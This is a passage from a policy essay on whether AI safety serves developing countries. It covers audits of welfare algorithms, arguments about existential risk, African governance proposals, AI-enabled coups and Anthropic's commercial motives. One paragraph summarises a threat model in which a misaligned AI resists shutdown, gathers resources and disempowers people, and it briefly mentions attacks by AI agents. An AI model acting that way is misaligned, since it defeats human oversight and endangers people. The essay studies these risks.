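The results support Orembo's point about testing. The small models are probably too weak to alarm a frontier evaluator, and Amodei's compute threshold would exempt them from testing anyway. But the results also show that access to frontier AI matters for deployment risk, because the Hausa speaker who could reach the frontier model got much safer advice. Open-weight models do not fully make up for losing that access. One of the small models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, had the largest drop in score, from 1.83 to −0.33. A larger or newer version might do better, but a clinic with one old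 laptop may not be able to run it.

### Public systems that nobody has checked

Much of the evidence on automated welfare comes from Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a Latin American system that used 280 variables from seven government sources to score 3.9 million children for welfare risk. Eticas found that the system worked in practice as a detector of poverty and often scored children who were not in its training data. Outsiders cannot check this, because the audit, finished in March 2020, remains unpublished and the paper does not name the country.

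Other cases are easier to verify. In Buenos Aires, the authorities could legally use a facial recognition system only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Court-ordered examinations found that they had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on it, and a court ruled the system unconstitutional. The group LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments that a rural employment scheme made through Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and documented delays and rejections. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access to it.

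Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although researchers have identified 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They argue that the new AI safety institutes will not close this gap because their mandates cover frontier models and leave out systems already in use. Northern institutes have the same limitation, but Northern countries have other forms of scrutiny. Eticas carries out audits for clients, so it has an interest in concluding that funders should require more of them, though the Buenos Aires ruling does not depend on its account.

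### What counts as existential

Orembo calls deployment risks "existential" because of their slow violence. Singh and Vale develop this idea further in an older essay, *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They wrote it in about 2021 for a lexicon published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry. They argue that people who study existential risk pay too much attention to the hazard, such as an asteroid or a superintelligent machine. Whether a hazard destroys a society also depends on how exposed that society is and how well it can recover. A shock that a rich country would survive could therefore threaten the existence of a poorer population.

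Singh and Vale apply this argument to weapons, jobs and the environment. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had attacked retreating troops with weapons that could find their own targets. Chatbots threaten call-centre work in countries such as the Philippines, where people who lost their jobs would have little to fall back on. Mining materials for AI hardware and dumping the hardware after use would do the most damage where environmental agencies are short of money. Singh and Vale think these dangers get less attention partly because they are hard to picture and have no obvious technical solution.

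Singh and Vale also use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe to challenge the usual focus on extinction. His definition includes a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They argue that a world that escaped hostile superintelligence but left vulnerable populations in misery amid ecological collapse should qualify.

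The word "irremediably" matters because later generations might repair even terrible economic damage, but they could not repair extinction. Extinction would also kill everyone in the South, so unequal exposure does not make it a Northern concern. Singh and Vale show that a danger can be existential for some populations and not for others. They also claim that present risks to the South deserve greater concern than future superintelligence, but supporting that claim requires comparing how likely each danger is, which they barely attempt. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 has made loss of control harder to dismiss as a thought experiment.

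The two kinds of danger may be connected, however. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the social and political damage that existing AI does could make other threats to humanity worse. If so, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to reduce that damage.

### Moratoria, a treaty and an African institute

These critics want more regulation. On 3 July 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement for a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), the forum has 45 member organisations and the alliance has 26. The coalitions write that AI's current trajectory has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", and they blame Chinese corporations as well as American ones.

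That language is close to the confinement claim, but the demands are very different. The full text, published by the African policy organisation CIPESA (2026), calls for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. The coalitions also want a binding treaty to hold transnational companies accountable for human rights violations and environmental damage in their supply chains.

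They ask developers to follow the precautionary principle, which broadly means guarding against serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Amodei's case for pacing rests on similar reasoning. They also borrow the climate-agreement principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which the countries that did most to cause a problem carry more of the cost. For AI, this would mean international funding for AI infrastructure and models that communities in the South control. They also want a public computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The statement does not mention extinction, nor does it specify how governments would define social scoring or who would enforce the moratorium.

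Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), a group of 25 researchers and practitioners mostly at African institutions, offer a more detailed programme in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They want AI law based on human rights, an African AI Safety Institute and public education about AI. They also propose an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum that could bargain with technology companies on behalf of its members. Orembo also favours a regional institute under the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could build one alone.

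The main statistic cited for this case comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found that only 11 of 41 African countries (26.8 per cent) showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. But researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the African Union adopted its continental AI strategy. The index also measures how much governments and others are doing about AI safety, not how much harm AI causes.

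Segun and colleagues rely largely on individual cases and press reports as evidence of the harms. OpenAI banned accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremists online, archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from violent groups. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Nigeria's request that Twitter let it delete posts has little to do with AI, and the evidence on credit scoring is a scholar's warning and an anecdote from South Africa.

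Segun and colleagues do not reject frontier safety. They sort African risks into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society. These are the three categories in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 safety summit in Britain. They also want the African institute to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models itself.

The safety agenda is already broader on paper than its critics sometimes suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers labour markets, human autonomy and the concentration of power as well as dangerous capabilities. But discussing these harms in a review is a much weaker measure than letting a regulator block a model because of them, which Amodei's plan would not allow.

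### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

If people and governments can attend to both kinds of danger, deployment risk is no reason to talk less about extinction. Singh and Vale believe that visions of an AI apocalypse distract from present hazards. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

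The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still thought more likely than catastrophe. The one worrying result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

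This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction claim, but the participants were all American or British and read only a few headlines before answering. Orembo's complaint is about which languages evaluators include and which systems institutes test. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that an experiment on newspaper readers cannot settle that complaint.

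News coverage gives some evidence from beyond Britain and America. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined reporting on AI risks in 27 countries, none of them in Latin America. Journalists wrote most about societal risks, then legal and rights-related ones, and there was little sign that doomsday rhetoric dominated. Campaigners who fear extinction also have a practical reason to discuss present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

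The best evidence on whether institutions are being distracted comes from what politicians have done. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates and steers companies and legislators towards future dangers, which draws effort away from present harms. They find little support for most of these steps. Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but readers can check the order and the bills themselves.

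These examples are limited because they come from the United States, where governments have enough staff to work on several problems at once. A ministry with two AI specialists might have to choose. Even there, preventing extinction may not be the main competing use of money. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 and allocates less than 0.5 per cent of it to oversight and governance. Spending on frontier safety cannot account for the rest. In Brazil, at least, enthusiasm for AI seems to have done more than fear of it to leave harms unexamined.

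The United Nations panel has shown that one body can address both kinds of risk. Its 40 members come from every region, and Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It also warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophe.

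### Where this case and the confinement claim part

Both groups of critics object that a few countries and companies decide what safety means, a complaint that a Pakistani delegate also made in Geneva, but the groups want different remedies. Those who think compute thresholds and chip quotas confine frontier AI to the North will want to loosen them. Orembo, the two coalitions, and Segun and colleagues want more rules and testing, directed at how people use AI. Even if Washington abolished every threshold and quota, that would not change a welfare score that wrongly treats poverty as a sign of danger.

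The rules would also apply to different organisations. Amodei's proposals are aimed at a few frontier companies, while rules on deployment would bind the ministries, police forces and lenders that use AI, many of which are in the South. Ugandan police, for example, say facial recognition cameras have helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects, and the moratorium the two coalitions want could force them to stop using the cameras. A start-up in Lagos that would never come near a compute threshold might have to pay for an audit. A government can therefore endorse the confinement claim without changing anything it does at home, but taking deployment risk seriously would mean letting outsiders inspect its systems.

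Both concerns also arise over access to models. An African safety institute would need to use a frontier model to test how it behaves in Hausa or Kanuri. Existing safety institutes often get access before release through voluntary agreements with developers, so an African institute would probably need those companies' consent too.

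## The case that developing countries need frontier safeguards most

Some researchers, many of them African, take the extinction-risk warnings seriously and think developing countries would make a serious mistake by dismissing them. They argue that if a frontier system caused a global catastrophe, it would also harm countries that had no part in building it, and poor countries would have the fewest doctors, engineers and savings to respond with. On this view, developing countries have at least as much reason as the United States to want limits on the companies that build these systems.

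Poverty matters most in disasters that people could survive. A power outage caused by a cyberattack, for example, would probably last longer in a country with few engineers to repair the grid. Some poor places may be less exposed to certain attacks, though, because their economies rely less on computers.

A powerful model that a company releases in one country tends to reach others, including those without the security teams and public health laboratories needed to adapt to its harms. A common argument for releasing such models is that societies will adapt, for instance by fixing software faster and watching for disease outbreaks. That may be true of countries with good teams and laboratories, but it offers little reassurance to the rest.

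### Six reasons to care

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) set out the fullest version of this case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. Cecil Abungu, one of the two lead authors, coordinates the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety.

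People who make this case start with jobs. Many developing countries have relied on selling cheap labour, in factories and more recently in call centres and software services. If AI can do the service work for less, Northern companies may bring it home and automate it. Robots could later do the same to factory work. Most of the gains would go to the countries that develop the technology, which people making this case assume are the North and China.

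Abungu and colleagues also note that Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most armed conflicts in recent decades. They argue that AI weapons could make it easier to attack, because an attacker risks fewer soldiers, and could give small groups abilities that once required an army. AI might also guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Militias in poor countries may lack the skills and computing power to run such systems, but the paper points out that foreign backers could supply them. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have all been accused of sending drones and weapons to the warring factions in Sudan.

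Dictators could use AI agents to watch opponents constantly, and could send machines against protesters when soldiers might refuse to shoot. Abungu and colleagues think this danger is greater where courts are corrupt, civil society is short of money and data protection laws are weak or missing. They go too far when they call it "infinitely likely" that a history of repression will embolden later officials, since they also describe the wave of democratisation that began in the 1970s.

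The evidence on manipulation is less direct. One survey found that people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and other research links less schooling to greater belief in scientific misinformation. Abungu and colleagues infer that a persuasive AI would more easily mislead people in developing countries. Their inference is plausible, but they cite no experiment that tests it.

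They also fear that AI will entrench Western values, because developers train models mostly on Western text and then adjust them using human judgements or written principles. One study they cite found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the change to training on human feedback. A Rwandan state attorney gives an example in The New Times of what a model could miss. In trials after the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi, the Kinyarwanda word *gukora*, which normally means "to work", was a euphemism for "to kill". A system that translated testimony literally could miss evidence of murder.

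The last danger is mass death, and this part of the paper is closest to Amodei's views. Developers cannot yet specify goals precisely enough to be sure a system will pursue what people want, and human raters sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake. A capable system with the wrong goal might resist shutdown, gather resources and disempower or kill people who could interfere. Abungu and colleagues think such deaths would be particularly unjust in countries that had neither built the system nor gained much from it.

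Frontier safeguards would help with only some of these dangers. Amodei's proposed tests mainly concern war and mass death. A model could pass all of them and still replace call-centre workers, help a government watch its critics or treat Western customs as normal. A very safe model might destroy more jobs, because companies would trust it with more work. Abungu and colleagues make a good case that developing countries should care about frontier AI, but a weaker case that safety testing is their greatest need.

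They doubt that governments can protect their citizens through domestic law alone. People can get round a national block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location, and the data centres that run a model may be abroad. At the end of 2024 they knew of no regulator in the South that had investigated the use of AI in its own country. They therefore want governments to use expert study groups, coalitions and diplomacy to influence AI while companies are still developing it.

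Tombe (2026) argues in *Priorities for Africa* that global governance is not enough and that African countries need stronger national and regional responses. Global governance and local responses suit different dangers. Although a Ugandan law cannot stop an American model from escaping human control, it can limit how Ugandan police use facial recognition.

### What leverage these countries have

Diplomacy works better for governments that have something to bargain with. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) looked for such leverage by asking how a dangerous system could pass through a developing country while it was being built.

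A company might train a frontier AI system in a developing country. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, the best of which ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there. A host government could require companies to report large training runs, make data centres check who was renting their machines, and send inspectors. Abungu and colleagues accepted that American law would remain the main constraint on American companies, and thought the United States was unlikely to bar countries like India from the most powerful chips. Just over a year later, the Biden administration's diffusion framework proposed a quota on such chips for India, which suggests that a host government's leverage depends partly on American permission.

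Human feedback is another possible source of leverage. Companies often improve a model by asking people to compare its answers, then training it to give the kind they prefer. Some of these workers live in developing countries. Sama, a San Francisco firm that did labelling work for OpenAI, reportedly paid workers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments raise the minimum wage for this work, require psychological support and increase taxes on the industry, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

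Higher wages might be good for the workers, but they are a doubtful way to make AI safer. The companies could probably afford them, as Abungu and colleagues concede, or could move the work to another country. Companies also use human feedback to make models less harmful, so a company that bought less of it might build a model just as capable but more dangerous. Abungu and colleagues add that aid and loan conditions could persuade reluctant governments to raise the taxes. Such an offer would confirm the suspicions of anyone who already sees AI safety as a Northern project.

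Developers in the South could also make a dangerous system by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which means training it further on new examples and is much cheaper than building a model from scratch. Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, came from fine-tuning a Meta model on about 70,000 of users' conversations with ChatGPT. An early assessment using GPT-4 as the judge rated its quality at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. More targeted tests of such imitations found that they often copied a stronger model's style but lacked its knowledge, although better training data could narrow the gap.

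Abungu and colleagues want anyone who fine-tunes the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to the government. If a model of comparable ability posed severe or very uncertain risks, its developer would need approval to release it. Abungu and colleagues would ease the assessments at first for developers with little money, and they admit that most Southern governments lack regulators strong enough to enforce such rules. Gupta and Reddie's worry about compliance costs for small laboratories applies more directly to this proposal than to Amodei's compute threshold, because many more Southern developers can afford to fine-tune a model than to train a frontier model.

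The technical leverage is also limited to very few countries. Much of the paper's evidence comes from India and Singapore, and the 2024 paper doesn't count Singapore as part of the Global South. Kenya ranked last of 62 countries in one of the AI rankings Abungu and colleagues use.

Countries without supercomputers can still bargain over treaties. In the 1990s, world trade rules began to require at least 20 years of patent protection, including for medicines. As HIV spread, South Africa and other developing countries argued that public health mattered more than patents. In 2001, the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license cheaper copies of medicines without the patent holder's consent. India successfully pressed for the 2015 Paris climate agreement to place greater responsibilities on rich countries than on poor ones. Both agreements were achievements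 for developing countries, but neither made a powerful country give up a technology it wanted.

Southern governments could also use this influence to weaken AI rules. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2018 report arguing that even a fraction of the growth AI might bring to the United States and China would transform African economies. They fear that governments persuaded by such forecasts will oppose strict safeguards, and they suggest training conferences to teach officials about the dangers. But they do not estimate how much a slower pace would harm countries where faster growth or better medicine could save many lives. An official would need some idea of that harm to decide how much caution was worthwhile.

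Abungu and colleagues also warned in their 2023 paper that if developing countries had to fight for a voice in AI negotiations, the result would probably be "deep suspicion" and weak support for whatever others proposed.

### Whether safety helps development

Governments may be more receptive to AI safety if it does not slow growth. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that spending on safety brings "development dividends". They wrote the article for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and use "Global Majority" for roughly the same countries as the Global South.

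Their best example is a 2022 ransomware attack, in which criminals locked up computers at more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and demanded payment. The attack led to a national emergency and cost the economy about 2.4 per cent of annual GDP. AI that is good at hacking could make such attacks more frequent and severe. Their figure for cybercrime in Africa cannot be right. They write that it cost African countries 10 per cent of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021, but Africa's economies produced more than $2 trillion that year, so $4.12 billion was well under 1 per cent.

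Wiaterek and colleagues also argue that people adopt technology they trust. They credit security and institutional backing for the success of M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone. They cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as an example of what can happen when planners neglect local risks.

These cases support spending on computer security and on adapting technology to local conditions. They provide little evidence on whether anyone should test frontier models before release, because Wiaterek and colleagues define safety broadly enough to include bias and job losses. Costa Rica might have reduced its losses through better security in its own ministries, without any limit on what AI companies build.

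The argument about trust is also hard to reconcile with the one about manipulation. Wiaterek and colleagues say that people in these countries already trust AI, and hope safety rules will speed its adoption further. Abungu and colleagues treat the same trust as a weakness that a manipulative system could exploit.

### Coups in countries that import AI

Some people who worry that AI could concentrate power expect AI-enabled coups to come first in countries that use frontier AI without producing it. An American company designs its safeguards mainly around American law and politics, so a model that refused to help overthrow the government in Washington might still help plotters elsewhere. In its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance, for example, Anthropic insisted on protections for Americans.

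A foreign government or company might also back a small local group in exchange for minerals or market access. The United Fruit Company, an American business that owned vast tracts of land in Guatemala, helped bring about a coup there in 1954. More recently, journalists reported that Huawei technicians had helped the authorities in Uganda and Zambia track opposition leaders.

*AI-enabled coups* describes several ways plotters could use AI. It might help them develop autonomous weapons without a large staff who could expose the plan, or hack into robots that an army already uses. Plotters might not need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces stayed out. AI could also help them plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find legal weaknesses in a constitution.

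Military methods of seizing power with AI depend on exclusive access to advanced AI or on an army that already relies on robots, and both are more likely in the United States or China than in Guatemala. Anyone who hoped to dominate the world would also have good reason to start in the country with the best AI. Developing countries look more exposed to cheaper methods such as propaganda and surveillance. The first coup with substantial help from AI may well happen in a country that imports its AI, though this would be partly because coups are already more common in poorer countries.

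Amodei's four tests do not cover the seizure of political power. A company could train its models to refuse to help with coups anywhere, but its staff would then have to judge which foreign governments were legitimate and how much surveillance to allow them. This might protect citizens from their own rulers while making their country more dependent on a company in California.

### Who should write the rules

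Developing countries have a reason to want safeguards against a shared danger, but that does not give Washington or Anthropic the right to write them. India accepted that climate change was dangerous and still fought over who should cut emissions. The Rwandan attorney in The New Times wants developing countries to join the debate about AI's dangers now, but asks who "we" includes when experts say what "we" must do.

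The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian published Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* in September 2026. Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes about development in Africa, considers apocalyptic claims unproven but thinks frontier systems are gaining abilities faster than institutions can respond. The article takes seriously the suspicion that leading companies want rules to entrench their dominance, but argues that this doesn't justify having no rules. It calls for the United Nations to lead instead, with a formal voice for countries that have no frontier companies.

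Ohemeng-Boamah wants companies to be required to report serious incidents, independent evaluators to have meaningful access to frontier models, and governments to test emergency powers to suspend a dangerous system. The article also recommends seven UN measures that an advisory body proposed in 2024, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund, but none of these could compel a company to switch off a model. Ohemeng-Boamah expects national governments to do that, using the leverage they have because AI companies need energy, public contracts and export permissions. The US government holds most of that leverage over the leading American companies.

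There is also a practical case for including the South. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, argues that companies could exploit gaps in an agreement that left countries out, and that wider participation would make international rules more legitimate.

Not all Southern organisations want strict rules, however. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* asks for flexible frameworks and examples of good practice instead of detailed requirements, so that African countries can design their own policies. *AI and the Global South* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, recommends combining flexible policies with safeguards. Flexibility makes sense for credit scoring or medical translation, where local conditions matter a lot. It is riskier for frontier models, because a developer could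 look for the country with the easiest test.

### Who pays for safety research in the South

Sceptics could reply that some of these researchers belong to a movement that Northern donors support, and funding records partly confirm this. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a research fellowship for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. The fellowship focused on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future.

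The ILINA Program has also sought money for $12,000 stipends to help Africans enter research on existential risk, according to *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a page on the charity funding site Manifund. Abungu said the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, in California, would receive the money on ILINA's behalf. Open Philanthropy has supported similar work in Latin America, recommending $77,000 for AI safety scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*.

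The links to the publications themselves are looser. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, which published the 2024 paper, has received money from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, Jim Balsillie. Google gives unrestricted funds to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its authors' findings. Wiaterek co-founded the Centre for AI Security and Access, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed as a possible recipient in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*. The listing does not show that the fund paid the centre. None of these records shows an AI company paying for either of Abungu's papers.

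Donors can still influence which questions researchers study and who is hired to study them. ILINA's *JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites projects that would guide African policymakers "in ways aligned with AI safety objectives", so fellows on that track start with an aim already chosen for them. More African papers on extinction risk would therefore be weak evidence that Africans in general had become more worried about it.

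A researcher's funding cannot show that their argument is wrong, though, or that they do not believe it. The 2023 paper even cites the hiring preferences of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that favoured specialists in American, European, British and Chinese policy, as an example of the field's neglect of the South.

Northern money also supports African research with a broader focus. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund an AI safety project at the University of Cape Town, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. The project aims to develop safety frameworks suited to African conditions and to help Africans shape international policy. The Global Center on AI Governance, which helps lead the project, also lists work with Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation. If Northern funding were enough to discredit research, some of the work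 on present harms would be discredited too.

Local groups without large donors struggle to do much. In Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa*, a volunteer-run group that has trained 40 people from six countries, 22 of whom finished the course, appealed for money to complete their projects. African governments could make the field less dependent on foreign donors by paying for some of this research themselves, but no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute when Segun and colleagues surveyed the continent in 2025.

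## Whether the companies' motives are commercial

The intent version of the confinement claim is about what company leaders want, which outsiders can only infer. The fact that a rule benefits Anthropic is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because both a cynic and someone who sincerely thought Anthropic's practices were the safe ones, and wanted rivals to adopt them, would propose it. Better evidence would be behaviour that fits only one of them. A cynic would time warnings to suit investors, lobby in private for weaker rules than he praised in public, and avoid large sacrifices. If the warnings were only a sales technique, people with no money in the companies would have little reason to repeat them.

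### The share offering and the cheaper rivals

Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic seemed close to what might be the biggest initial public offering in history, as Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* pointed out. The company completed the sale on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei published his sequel, and the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

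The September essay was a risky way to sell shares, although its timing invites suspicion. Hindustan Times reported speculation that Anthropic would have to amend its filing with regulators, and that its bankers might lower the valuation or postpone the sale. But, as Liu Shaoshan points out, danger also makes a technology look strategically important, and so more valuable. The jump in November doesn't show which effect was stronger. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

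Amodei also began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he had a company to take public, so he probably didn't invent the fear for investors. This doesn't explain why he called for a slowdown in that particular month.

Altman gave up little by ruling out a 2026 share listing for OpenAI, though his sacrifice seemed larger than Amodei's. He told Fortune that the safety problems made this "an ill-advised moment to go public", but OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Amodei went ahead with his company's offering. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) took this to mean that Amodei's concern was genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions".

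Competition from cheap open-weight models is another possible motive, but there is little evidence that they were taking Anthropic's customers. Chinese models lead in downloads from Hugging Face, but a download brings in no revenue, and many of those downloading them would never have paid for Claude. Anthropic's paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), states that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones, though Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down a competitor before selling shares. The paper also describes a future Anthropic wants to prevent, in which Huawei and Alibaba win customers around the world with models that are cheaper and good enough, so Anthropic does see at least a future commercial threat.

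### Who would control the oversight

In *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, the former UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos welcomes the call to slow down but distrusts the institutions that would manage it. She thinks the standards body that Hassabis proposes would give AI companies too much influence over its finances and operation. She also asks who would select Amodei's embedded evaluators, and suspects he may be trying to pre-empt government regulation as pressure for it grows in Congress and the states.

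Karpf focuses on the evaluators' pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they would eventually apply for those jobs. Matching the salaries would probably make them depend on funders with a stake in the company. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose fines. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

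Ramos's suspicion about pre-emption fits Anthropic's record poorly. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in 2025 the company lobbied members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. This angered officials in the Trump administration, whose goodwill most technology companies were seeking. Amodei has kept to that position. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as wanting any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

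Karpf also writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, although the proposal in the June essay would let the government block a model. His criticism applies better to Anthropic's current arrangement, because the company invited its own evaluators, including the non-profit METR, and no law yet requires it to invite METR back. The terms do give the evaluators some independence. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei promised that they could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. METR then estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate was awkward for a company urging others to slow down, but it supported Amodei's claim that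 AI was speeding up.

### What the companies ask for in Washington

American companies must disclose how much they spend lobbying the federal government and on which subjects. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, both records at the time. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that these figures had reached $2.11 million and $1.53 million by the third quarter. Anthropic listed export controls among its subjects. OpenAI listed safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. It might need that protection for any joint slowdown.

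These filings don't show what a company wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a company that lists a bill may support or oppose it, and that the amount spent doesn't show that the lobbying worked. The filings are more useful when compared with public positions. Anthropic lobbied on the AI Overwatch Act, which would tighten chip controls, and Amodei had already praised the bill in his June essay. Testifying for Anthropic in the Senate in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. On chips, at least, nothing in this record suggests that Anthropic's private lobbying contradicts its public position.

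OpenAI's record is less consistent. In March 2025 it offered to cooperate with the government in return for relief from regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats such offers as a sign of how directly companies use rivalry with China to influence policy at home. Eighteen months after its offer, Altman endorsed a slower pace. The attack by his company's agents may have changed his mind, or he may have seen that the politics had changed.

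Much of the industry's political effort goes into resisting rules. AI companies increased their lobbying in the first half of 2026, partly to stop tougher regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reports that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, more than four times as much as Anthropic. It also reports that the industry put more than $190 million into super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on American elections.

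Meta's opposition is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide plot. Meta can afford audits as easily as OpenAI can, so if big companies were conspiring to raise costs for everyone else, Zuckerberg should have welcomed the plan. Anthropic could still have a scheme of its own. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from years of covering companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is only a reporter's judgement, but Karpf, who is much more hostile, reached the same one.

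### Research on regulatory capture

In the economist George Stigler's classic account of regulatory capture, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Capture doesn't require bribery or even bad faith, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process "need not be a corrupt one".

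In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 known methods by which companies influence regulation, then searched 100 news articles, written around large AI events, for examples. They found 249. The most common were shaping how people talk and think about AI, and evading or contesting existing laws on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. The arguments that most often accompanied these methods were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

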